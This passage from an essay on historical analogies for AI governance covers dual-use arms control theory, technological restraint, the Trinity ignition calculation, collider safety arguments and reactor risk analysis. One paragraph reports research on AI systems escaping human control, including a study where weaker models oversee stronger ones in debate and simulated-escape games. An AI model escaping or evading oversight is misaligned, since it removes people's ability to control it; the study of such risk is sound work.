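The table has a similar weakness. Four yes-or-no features can combine in 16 ways, and Vermeer's four examples cover only four of them. Encryption and genetic engineering differ both in whether they are dual-use and in whether they involve controllable physical assets, so comparing them cannot show which difference made encryption harder to control. Classifying genetic engineering as not dual-use is also debatable. Vermeer limits that classification to policy at the time of the Asilomar conference and treats biological weapons separately, which leaves out the Soviet weapons programme of those years.

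Genetic engineering is another test of the table. Biologists respected the pause on recombinant DNA. In 2018, however, a Chinese scientist announced the first babies with edited genomes, having broken Chinese rules and ignored repeated warnings from other scientists. He later received a three-year prison sentence. Both episodes belong in the same column, so the four features cannot explain why they ended differently. Vermeer attributes the difference to the fact that researchers in the 1970s had a narrow, technical safety problem to settle, while editing embryos raised ethical questions and involved more people and more money. On this account, agreement among those involved matters more than anything in the table.

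People comparing technologies may judge the same feature differently. Vermeer sees AI as similar to nuclear weapons in requiring a very high level of technology and expertise. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological arms control on eight dimensions and rates AI's barriers to entry as low. It gives AI the least favourable rating on the other seven as well. Both views are defensible, because training a frontier model is very expensive and running a copy of one is not. Anyone comparing barriers to entry therefore has to specify whether they mean training a model or running one.

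### Vaynman and Volpe's theory of dual-use arms control

In 2023, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe examined a larger set of cases. They point out that every modern arms control agreement limits something with at least some civilian use, so dual use alone cannot explain why agreements fail. They divide dual use into two variables, which *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applied to AI.

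Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on what the equipment looks like, whether the military and civilian versions are developed separately, how each is deployed and how quickly one can be converted into the other. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but many military drones look just like civilian ones. Inspectors need to see more when military and civilian uses are harder to tell apart.

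Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, and it usually increases as the technology gets cheaper. It determines how much inspectors could learn about things unrelated to the agreement. Inspectors at a drone factory might learn how a country's army fights and how its companies make batteries, whereas visiting a reactor would tell them little about its tanks.

If a technology's military uses are hard to distinguish from its civilian ones but it has few uses overall, governments can accept intrusive inspections because these would expose few other secrets. If it is widely used but its military uses are easy to distinguish, governments can rely on satellites and spies. Vaynman and Volpe call technologies that are both hard to distinguish and widely used a "dead zone", because governments would need intrusive inspections but could not tolerate them.

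They tested this on 24 weapons technologies. Some changed type over time, which gave 29 episodes.

| Type of technology | Episodes | Examples | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | 2 | Long-range missiles after 1970; early satellites | Agreements on both |
| Hard to distinguish, few uses | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology; early rockets | Agreements on three, some with intrusive inspections |
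| Easy to distinguish, many uses | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery | Many agreements, with few or limited inspections |
| Hard to distinguish, many uses | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones, later satellites | One agreement, on biological weapons, with serious verification problems |

The design is strong because Vaynman and Volpe tried to cover every modern weapons technology, including those on which negotiations failed. They also left out components and general technologies such as microprocessors and electricity. Most of these would have fallen into the dead zone and had no treaties, but governments had little reason to limit electricity in the first place, so including such cases would have made the theory look better than it deserved.

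### Satellites as a worked example

Satellites make a good test because both variables changed while the main negotiators stayed the same. When the space age began in 1957, military and civilian satellites had different designs and behaved differently in orbit. In 1966 American intelligence thought it would be "extremely difficult" for the Soviet Union to hide bombs in orbit. Satellites also had few uses, mainly surveillance and some science. Under these conditions, the theory predicts that an agreement would be possible without inspections. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit and did not provide for inspections of satellites.

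In the 1970s military space technology became harder to distinguish from civilian. Military and civilian satellites began to follow similar orbits, and new spacecraft could approach and dock with others. A craft that can repair a satellite can also sabotage it without being converted. Soviet officials worried that the US space shuttle, which Americans considered civilian, could attack their satellites or drop a nuclear weapon on Moscow.

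Integration increased too. Armies came to depend on satellites for navigation, communications and targeting, and shipping companies and other businesses used commercial satellites. Space technology was now in the dead zone, so the theory predicts that talks would fail. The superpowers tried to limit anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89, and failed each time. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a full ban, and that the information inspections disclosed could create "an unacceptable risk".

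Cold War hostility does not explain the failure to limit anti-satellite weapons well, because in June 1979 the same two governments signed a treaty limiting long-range missiles while their talks on anti-satellite weapons were making no progress. Missiles, unlike satellites, had become easier to distinguish from civilian technology. In 1964 a proposed missile freeze had failed partly because Soviet missiles and space launchers used the same boosters and launch sites. By the 1970s most missiles sat in underground silos that looked nothing like a civilian launch pad, and the Americans stopped asking for inspections. Still, the two governments may simply have wanted limits on missiles more than limits on anti-satellite weapons.

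### Whether AI is in the dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be in the dead zone and conclude that efforts to control it will face insurmountable challenges. *The Manhattan Trap* uses their theory to argue that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. AI does seem to fit their variables, since the purpose of an AI system is hard to see from outside, and armies, banks and hospitals may run their systems on the same kinds of chips. But AI resembles electricity and microprocessors, which Vaynman and Volpe excluded, more than it resembles a warship. Their conclusion about AI therefore goes beyond the kind of technology they tested.

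An agreement could also avoid having to distinguish military from civilian uses by limiting both. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime that would limit the computing power used in training. Every cluster of AI chips above a certain size would have to be in a monitored data centre, and new chips could go only to those centres. Inspectors would have to tell forbidden training runs from permitted work, but they would not need to know whether a model was military or civilian. This is close to Vermeer's first scenario, in which control depends on physical assets. Control would become much harder if small clusters could run a catastrophically dangerous model, because inspectors would then have to monitor those clusters too.

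Limiting both uses does not solve the disclosure problem, since inspectors in a data centre might still learn military or commercial secrets. Governments may also agree to intrusive inspections but not use them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand inspections of suspicious sites, but that none have taken place. The paper also reports that researchers have developed ways to estimate the computing power used to train a model, in some cases from how the hardware was used. These methods might reveal less than access to the model would.

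Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments facing a technology in the dead zone should regulate how countries use it rather than whether they possess it. Violations would be easier to see, but other governments could respond only after the damage was done. That delay may be acceptable for a cyberattack on one company, but not for an AI system that could cause a global catastrophe.

### Technologies that people held back from

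For AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, researchers looked for cases in which someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because it would harm others. They found candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching the literature, then chose promising ones to study. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists the three cases they had investigated by October 2023.

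| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value forgone | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering to cool the planet | Large countries and global organizations | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the necessary experiments |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements |
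| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | Drug companies and ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives in the COVID-19 pandemic | Boards are blamed for harm but get little credit for benefits |

In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Rick Korzekwa draws some tentative lessons. Social norms can be a strong deterrent, especially when regulators enforce them. A few scientists can strongly influence a field while it is young. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold in two years. Preventing people from using a technology also slows its development. Regulation and public opposition reduced the number of nuclear plants built after about 1970, so the industry had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply.

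Korzekwa's biggest doubt is whether those who held back had much to gain. Society would have gained a great deal from an earlier COVID-19 vaccine, but a drug company that finished two months sooner might not have earned much more. If so, the company gave up little, and the case is weak evidence that people can resist a profitable technology. Korzekwa expects AI companies to capture more of the value they create than builders of nuclear plants could, which would make AI harder to resist than the trillions in the table suggest.

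Maas, who collected the 55 analogies for AI, has a much longer list of about 160 candidate cases, many of which need much more investigation. His *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, even though many at the time thought them inevitable. For example, the physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. The Soviet Union cancelled an early version of the internet. Countries undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

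Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is. They remember the weapons that countries built better than the plans that countries abandoned, and historians may assume that an abandoned project would never have worked. This bias is real, but a list like his can also overstate restraint, because some of his cases reflect cost, bureaucratic infighting or political instability more than caution. He attributes the early decline of the electric car partly to the idea that petrol cars were more masculine, but the weak batteries of the time are at least as plausible an explanation.

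A list of successes also doesn't show how often restraint succeeds, because it leaves out the failures. Even if all 160 cases are genuine, they could be 80% of 200 temptations or 1% of 16,000, and we can't tell from the list which is closer to the truth. Maas does not expect restraint on AI to be easy. He notes that AI lacks features that helped in the past, such as a long, uncertain development path with nothing profitable to sell along the way.

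Loke chose cases more systematically in *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2021. Loke gathered 20 examples of private groups coordinating to reduce risks, spent an hour or two on each, and scored them on how far private actors led the effort, whether it addressed harm to third parties, and whether it concerned a technology. Seven examples stood out, and Loke analysed the six that had enough information.

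Loke found that self-governance seemed more likely when the danger was vivid, the government looked ready to step in and the field was small. Support from respected scientists and from gatekeepers, such as journals or large customers, also helped. Four companies had 80% of the market for made-to-order DNA, for example, and big pharmaceutical customers pressed them to screen orders. Attempts at self-governance in nanotechnology and synthetic biology failed, and each lacked at least one of these advantages.

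Including failures matters because a study of successes alone can mislead. Suppose eight of ten successful efforts took place in small fields, but so did 72 of 90 failed ones. The share is 80% in both groups, so the size of the field made no difference, but someone who studied only the successes could conclude that small size helped. AI Impacts deliberately collected only cases of restraint, so its three studies can suggest causes but cannot test them against failures.

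The two efforts Loke considers most successful, Szilard's campaign for secrecy and the Asilomar conference, were already famous. People write more about famous cases, so a researcher with an hour or two will find more evidence of whatever made them work. Katja Grace is more sceptical of Szilard's campaign, and if she is right, Asilomar is the only clear success of the two. Many of the six cases in Loke's comparison also come from biology, where later efforts could learn from earlier ones, so they are not fully independent. Loke acknowledges that, with so few cases, the findings may not apply elsewhere.

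### Combining history with backcasting

History can also inform backcasting, in which participants imagine a future they would like and reason back to the steps that could have led there. RAND and the Long Run Institute, which studies business and economic history, tried adding historical cases to such an exercise in Washington on 12 June 2024. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes the result.

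The 12 participants included business leaders, technologists and two former members of Congress. They split into two groups, each with a different vision of a flourishing society in 2045. In one vision, an AI tool lets billions of people take part directly in political decisions. In the other, people enhanced with AI live in harmony with people who are not. Each group spent the morning explaining how the world might have reached its vision.

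Over lunch, historians presented three case studies, on machines that displaced workers, the booms and busts that came with technologies such as electricity, and the monopolies of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The groups then revised their accounts, and their discussion shifted from mostly criticizing the scenarios they were given to talking more broadly about how institutions might change. Lempert and colleagues thought the history had helped.

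They acknowledge that they did not test this. Both groups heard the same history, so there was no comparison group without it. People might also think more broadly in the afternoon because they have already spent a morning on the problem. Participants had received a 30-page description of the cases beforehand, so even the morning sessions were not free of history. The choice of cases may also have shaped the conclusions, since participants ended up worrying about monopolies and volatile investment, the subjects of two of the three case studies.

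Lempert and colleagues suggest surveying participants before and after future workshops, analysing what they say, and giving the history to some groups but not others. Green and Armstrong could check their experts' forecasts against what happened. The results of a workshop about 2045 cannot be checked that way yet, but independent judges could rate the proposals without knowing which groups had heard the history.

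### What a few cases can establish

These comparisons are too small to show how likely an agreement on AI is. Vaynman and Volpe put five episodes in the dead zone, and none produced an agreement with reliable verification. If the true chance of such an agreement had been 30% each time, the chance of five failures in a row would still have been 0.7^5, or about 17%, so the record is compatible with control being difficult but far from hopeless. The evidence is weaker still because some of the same governments were involved in several of the episodes, so the episodes are not fully independent.

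A few cases are much better at refuting sweeping claims. South Africa built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them, which is a counterexample to the claim that a country will never give up a powerful weapon. Nuclear inspections are a counterexample to the claim that dual-use technology cannot be controlled. One well-documented exception is enough to refute a claim about what always happens, though it does not show how often the exception will recur.

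Changes within one technology's history can also be evidence of causes. The satellite talks are more convincing than a list of different technologies because the same governments negotiated throughout, and they recorded verification as a reason the talks failed. For AI, the satellite case raises the question of how much an inspector would have to see to verify a limit on chips. Engineers can study this now by testing monitoring methods in ordinary data centres and recording what else the methods reveal.

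## The Trinity test and the first calculation of a world-ending risk

The physicists who built the atomic bomb had no earlier case to consult when they asked whether it could ignite the atmosphere. If the first test destroyed the world, nobody would be left to learn from it, so they had to calculate the answer beforehand.

At a meeting of about eight physicists in Berkeley in 1942, Edward Teller pointed out that nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse, and wondered whether an atomic explosion might start them fusing throughout the air. Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, described the meeting in a 1991 interview with Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Robert Oppenheimer called Teller's idea "a terrible possibility" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe worked on the question and found ignition of the air "just incredibly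 unlikely". Teller later had another physicist, Emil Konopinski, study the problem in detail.

By the Trinity test of 16 July 1945, the idea that the bomb might set the atmosphere on fire had become a joke, and Enrico Fermi offered to take bets on it. Even so, James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire when the flash lasted longer than he expected.

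### Energy gained and energy lost

Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the calculation in a secret report of August 1946, thirteen months after the test. The wartime reasoning was probably similar.

Nuclei repel one another, so two nitrogen nuclei fuse only if they collide very fast, which requires extremely hot air. Each fusion can release about 17.7 million electronvolts, roughly a tenth of what a plutonium nucleus releases when it splits. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough, more nuclei would fuse and the reaction would spread. But hot nuclei also pass energy to electrons, which give it off as radiation. Air is so transparent to this radiation that most of it escapes without heating the nitrogen nearby. The reaction can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than radiation removes it.

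The three physicists called the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor". It is in the thousands at lower temperatures but drops to about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees. This margin is narrow, but they calculated it by exaggerating the danger wherever they were unsure, for instance by assuming that nitrogen nuclei fuse far more readily than anyone had reason to expect.

They also showed that no bomb could heat enough air to the dangerous temperature. Fusion would throw out fast helium nuclei that travel about 57 metres, so a hot region with a smaller radius would lose much of its energy through its edges. Heating a sphere of that radius to the dangerous temperature would take the complete fission of about a million kilograms of bomb material, even if all the energy went into the air. At most 1% would, which raises the requirement to about 100 million kilograms, compared with the roughly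 one kilogram that fissioned in the Trinity bomb.

The report's abstract, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, describes a chain reaction in air both as "impossible" and as merely not "likely". The last page mentions a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way, and calls further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support.

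Bethe (1946) gave the public a simpler argument. Air around a bomb reaches about a million degrees, while the centre of an ordinary star reaches about 20 million. Stars contain the same elements as air and water, yet their nuclear fuel takes millions of years or more to burn. A star can keep burning because its radiation escapes slowly through an enormous mass of gas, whereas a small pocket of hot air or water cools almost at once. Bethe treated the stars only as supporting evidence, since astronomers' figures for their inner temperatures also depended on theory.

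Batzel (1975), in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, reported that experimenters had since made the missing measurements of how often nitrogen nuclei fuse at energies near those required. His laboratory at Livermore also simulated a 375-megaton explosion, several times larger than any real one, with fusion rates set far above realistic values. The burning died out after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy. In 1979 two Livermore physicists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, calculated that igniting the sea would take a 20-million-megaton bomb and twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the oceans contain.

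### The three-in-a-million threshold

The 1946 report gives no probability of disaster. The famous figure comes from a magazine article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 after interviewing Compton. In her account, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the Earth had been more than "approximately three in one million", and the calculated chance came out slightly lower. Later writers such as Horgan often misstate this as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

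Bethe rejected the story. He said that Compton had never seen the calculations and that Buck had "completely misunderstood" him. In a 1976 letter that Inside Science quotes, he wrote, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

Teller remembered it a little differently, saying in a recording for Web of Stories that later measurements and calculations had raised the physicists' assurance from "one in a million" to "one in many trillions". He had also written to Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the physicists were then extrapolating further from known facts. So some of them may have talked loosely about one in a million, and Compton may have remembered that, but this does not show that anyone calculated such a figure or set it as a limit. A safety factor of 1.6 means that gains would have to be 60% larger, relative to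 losses, before the air could burn. Turning that into a probability would require an estimate of how likely an error of that size was, which the report does not give.

The threshold would also have been a strange one for Compton to choose. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, before counting future generations. Yet Buck also quotes him as saying it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

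### When the argument itself may be wrong

In March 1946 Percy Bridgman, a physicist about to win the Nobel Prize, wrote to Bethe about plans to explode a bomb underwater. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but doubted that anyone had "imagination enough" to foresee what might happen under untested conditions. He worried less about any particular step in the calculation than about relying on a calculation at all.

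Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this worry into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A safety report estimates only the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. The overall probability is that estimate multiplied by the probability that the argument is sound, plus the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed multiplied by the probability that it is flawed.

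Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader finds the argument solid and gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. Even if it is flawed, the reader thinks the catastrophe has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The first part of the formula is then about one in a billion, and the second is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

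The result depends heavily on P(X | not A), which is usually the number people know least about. In the table, the report's estimate stays at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw stays at one in a thousand.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Total chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | About 2 in a billion |

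In the last row, the possibility of error only doubles the estimate. Critics of a safety report therefore need to show that mistakes are common and also explain how a mistake in the report could make disaster plausible.

Ord and colleagues cite ample evidence that mistakes are common. One statistical study estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all papers received the scrutiny given to those in leading journals. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though lives are at stake. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying. Many such errors don't change a paper's conclusion, so the 11% figure is a poor guide to how often a whole argument fails.

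"Probing the Improbable" sorts failures in risk assessment into errors of calculation, model and theory. A calculation error can be as simple as confusing metric and imperial units, which is how NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999. A model can leave out something that the theory already covers. A theory can also be inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years from its loss of heat, before anyone knew that radioactivity was warming it.

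One example of a failed model comes from Los Alamos, where designers expected Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test in March 1954, to yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model had ignored the contribution of lithium-7, a common form of lithium in the fuel. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one fisherman died.

These expert physicists knew their experiment was dangerous and were still wrong by a factor of two to four, which makes Bethe's "simply impossible" sound overconfident. An error that large could have eliminated a safety factor of 1.6, but it would have made little difference to the factor of 100 million by which the Trinity bomb fell short of heating enough air. The ignition argument was strong mainly because it did not depend on a single narrow margin.

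### Particle colliders

Colliders accelerate particles almost to the speed of light and smash them together. Critics feared that collisions at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven or the Large Hadron Collider at CERN might cause one of three disasters. They might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. They might create a clump of "strange matter", a hypothetical substance more stable than ordinary matter, which would convert the planet into more of itself. Or they might tip empty space into a lower energy state, a change that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

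Physicists' main reply was that cosmic rays, many with more energy than any collider can produce, constantly strike the Moon and the stars without destroying them. The comparison is imperfect because debris from a cosmic ray collision usually flies off at high speed, while two beams meeting head-on may leave slow debris that has more time to react. An influential analysis for Brookhaven accounted for this difference and put the risk from strange matter below two in a billion per year of operation.

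Ord and colleagues counted around 30 steps in that analysis. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed, over a million times the risk it reported. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the argument, which had treated the Earth's own survival as evidence of safety. They repaired it and estimated a risk below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original bound.

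Giddings and Mangano gave several arguments that black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider would not endanger the Earth. Several physical theories imply that a tiny black hole would evaporate at once. If it did not, it would probably keep its electric charge, and any harm from charged black holes would already have happened, because those made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and other bodies. If that argument also failed, any black hole able to destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which astronomers observe to be very old. A critic has to refute all of these arguments, and a mistake in one need not invalidate the others. Ord and colleagues recommend building safety cases this way and having independent teams repeat the calculations.

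They still thought the risk needed more study. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and a disaster would kill the 6.5 billion people then alive, its probability must stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety case had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15%, and nobody had argued for a number that low. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) contrasts this with a talk in which Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40. No human argument is reliable enough to justify such a small number, even if he was right about what the physics implies.

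One objection is that extra uncertainty could just as well lower the risk. In general it could, but when an estimate is already close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. Another objection is that applying the formula would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that without a plausible mechanism, holding on to the pencil is just as likely to end the world as dropping it, so the two risks cancel out. The risk from colliders is harder to dismiss because physicists had proposed mechanisms for it, however unlikely.

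### What a clean record can show

The Trinity test did not ignite the atmosphere, and no later test has. If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so after n trials without a disaster, the risk per trial is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

For a single trial the exact upper bound is 95%, so Trinity's success alone ruled out almost nothing. Countries have since set off about 500 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, which lowers the bound to 3/500, or 0.6% per explosion. Lowering it to Buck's three in a million would take a million explosions without a disaster. The physical argument gives far more assurance than the record does. The bound also applies only if the next explosion resembles the earlier ones, so 500 safe explosions are weak evidence about a bomb of a completely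 new kind. For this reason, Bethe wanted a fresh calculation before the test of any improved design.

A clean record is even weaker evidence when a failure would leave nobody to record it. If 1,000 inhabited planets each ran the same risky experiment, everyone still alive afterward would have a clean record, whether the experiment had destroyed no planets or 999 of them. Reactor accident records don't have this problem, because plenty of people survive to count the accidents.

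The same problem affects estimates of natural extinction risk drawn from humanity's 2,000 centuries of survival. Researchers can avoid it by using evidence that does not depend on the observer having survived. Old white dwarfs are useful because a black hole could destroy one and leave astronomers elsewhere to notice. They are less useful for assessing a collapse of empty space, which would arrive at the speed of light, without warning. Tegmark and Bostrom assessed that risk using the age of the Earth. If such disasters were frequent, most observers would live early in the universe's history, before one reached them. The Earth formed about nine billion years after the Big Bang, which suggests that such disasters are rare. For atmospheric ignition, physicists could safely measure nitrogen fusion in a laboratory.

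### Tegmark's "Compton constant"

In 2025 Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked AI companies to make a calculation like the one before Trinity, saying "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'." *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, in the *Guardian*, reports that he wants them to work out the "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. PC Gamer reports that he put this probability at 90% and hoped that a standard shared by several companies would create political pressure for safety rules.

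The physicists of 1946 could base their calculations on an existing theory. They knew which reactions could release energy and how hot air loses it, and experiments had tested the underlying physics. Nobody has comparable laws relating an AI system's abilities to the chance that people lose control of it. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Engels, Baek, Tegmark and colleagues, estimated how often weaker AI systems could successfully oversee much stronger ones by having models play against each other in games. For the same gap in ability, oversight succeeded 52% of the time in a debate game but only 9% in a simulated escape. Which game is closer to reality is a matter of judgement. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), a mathematical model of a race between AI capabilities and oversight, likewise describes its measure of adequate oversight as "a modelling assumption, not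 a theorem about alignment".

The argument behind an AI risk estimate may well be more likely to be flawed than sound. Suppose someone calculates a 90% risk and there is an even chance that the argument is wrong. In the formula, the case where the argument is sound contributes 45% and the case where it is flawed contributes between 0% and 50%, so the total risk is between 45% and 95%. If a company calculated a risk of one in a million using an equally unreliable argument, the total could be anywhere from almost zero to 50%. Publishing the calculation would still help, because outsiders could challenge its assumptions one by one, but they could learn little from the headline number about how safe the system was.

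Some AI researchers now cite Trinity as an example of recklessness. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that in September 2026, AI researchers publicly acknowledged a non-zero chance that AI will kill off humanity within a decade. In a comment on that year's petition to pace AI development, OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao said that the Manhattan Project had thought it might ignite the oxygen in the atmosphere but went ahead with the test anyway. The worry was actually about nitrogen, and the Los Alamos physicists had good reason to dismiss it before the test.

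## The Reactor Safety Study and the arithmetic of rare accidents

The physicists at Los Alamos could show that no bomb would set the air on fire, but reactor engineers could not rule out a meltdown. Radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel after a reactor shuts down, and a core that loses its cooling water will melt unless a backup system cools it. How often that happens depends on how reliable the plant's pipes, pumps and staff are.

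In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated the consequences of a serious reactor accident for Congress, which was deciding how to insure the new nuclear power industry. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Brookhaven concluded that a sudden loss of coolant could kill 3,400 people if the emergency cooling and the containment building also failed. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, polled experts and put the chance of such an accident at around one in a million per reactor per year. It admitted that the true figure was unknown and would remain so.

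The AEC tried again in 1972. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led about 60 people for three years, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had replaced the AEC as regulator, published the result as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). According to an NRC historical sketch, some AEC officials had wanted to prove reactors safe by comparing meltdowns with other disasters.

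Operating experience was too limited to show how likely a meltdown was. American commercial plants had run for about 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year) without melting any fuel. By the 3/n rule for records with no accidents, this ruled out only rates above 1.5% per reactor-year. A rate just below that would still mean an average of more than one meltdown a year among the 100 plants that the industry expected to have by 1980. Rasmussen's team therefore had to estimate the probability of a meltdown from the rates of failures that happened often enough to measure.

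### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with one failure and traces its possible consequences. The Reactor Safety Study gives the example of a large pipe break. What happens next depends on four things: electric power, emergency cooling, the equipment that removes radioactivity from the air inside the plant, and the containment building. Each either works or fails, which gives 2^4 = 16 paths. But nothing else works without electric power, so the eight paths that follow a power failure reduce to one.

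The probability of a path is the frequency of the first failure multiplied by the probability of each later step, given the steps before it. One of the most important paths at Surry, a Virginia plant that the team studied in detail, began with a power cut:

1. The plant loses power from the grid about 0.2 times a year.
2. The backup system that supplies water to carry away the heat then fails with a probability of 0.00015.
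3. The chance that nobody restores grid power within about an hour is 0.2.

Multiplying these gives 0.2 × 0.00015 × 0.2 = 0.000006, or six core melts per million reactor-years.

The failure probability in the second step applies only during a power cut. With the grid working, the backup system would fail about 4 times in 100,000. Without grid power, some of the pumps depended on diesel generators, and Surry's two reactors shared one of these generators. An analyst who used the figure for a working grid would have underestimated the danger almost fourfold.

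Fault trees, which work backward from a failure to its causes, supply the probabilities for such steps. The team's example is a loss of electric power to the safety equipment, which needs alternating current to run and direct current for its controls. Losing either current counts as a loss of power, so the analyst joins the two failures with an "OR" gate and adds their probabilities. If each current fails once in 1,000 demands, the safety equipment loses power about twice in 1,000.

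Alternating current can come from the grid or from the plant's diesel generators. The supply fails only if both fail, so the analyst joins the two failures with an "AND" gate and multiplies their probabilities. If the grid were down one time in 20 and the diesels failed one time in 50, both would fail one time in 1,000. The analyst continues down the tree to valves, switches and human errors for which there are records. Many of the team's records came from coal and oil power stations and chemical plants, and the resulting failure rates typically had an uncertainty range of a factor of 10 to 100.

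### When backups fail together

Multiplying probabilities at an "AND" gate can give a badly wrong result. Suppose a plant has two cooling pumps, either of which is enough on its own, and each fails once in 100 demands. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in 10,000 demands.

Now suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures have a cause that stops both pumps, such as a mistake in the maintenance instructions. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The shared cause stops both pumps in 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of demands. Each pump also fails independently in 0.009 of demands, so both fail by coincidence in 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081. The total is 0.001081, or about one in 900 demands, roughly eleven times the first answer.

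A third pump would barely help. If the pumps failed independently, it would reduce the chance of losing them all to one in a million, but if the shared cause stops all three, the chance stays at about one in 1,000. Having a different technician maintain one of the pumps would help more.

Rasmussen's team knew that failures could share a cause, and spent much of its effort looking for shared hardware, operators and surroundings. Where it could not calculate a common-cause probability, it sometimes took a midpoint between two extremes. For example, it estimated the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the chain reaction, would all fail to enter the core. One rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods failed independently, all three would fail once in 10^12 attempts. If one in every 100 rod failures involved all the rods, all three would fail once in 10^6 attempts.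 The team took the square root of the product of these two probabilities, which is one in 10^9. An ordinary average would have been about 500 times higher.

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) wrote in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". They preferred to start from an actual case, a German reactor whose rapid shutdown system did not work when tested. From this case and 659 reactor-years of experience, they estimated that such systems would fail four to five times as often as Rasmussen's team had calculated, a much smaller error than the team's method might have produced.

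In March 1975, seven months before the final report, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama showed the danger of a common cause when burning cables disabled several backup systems that engineers had treated as independent. After five and a half hours, the operators lost the last of the eleven valves that kept the pressure low and had only one inadequate pump supplying water. They repaired the valves in time.

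The team put the chance that the fire would have melted the core at about 1 in 300. In part of that calculation, it treated the loss of the last four valves as a random event that could have come at any moment, but the valves worked by compressed air, which ran out. Lewis and colleagues compared this to watching a car travel 250 miles on a full tank and giving it a 15% chance of travelling 500 miles on the next tank.

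### A meltdown and a meteorite

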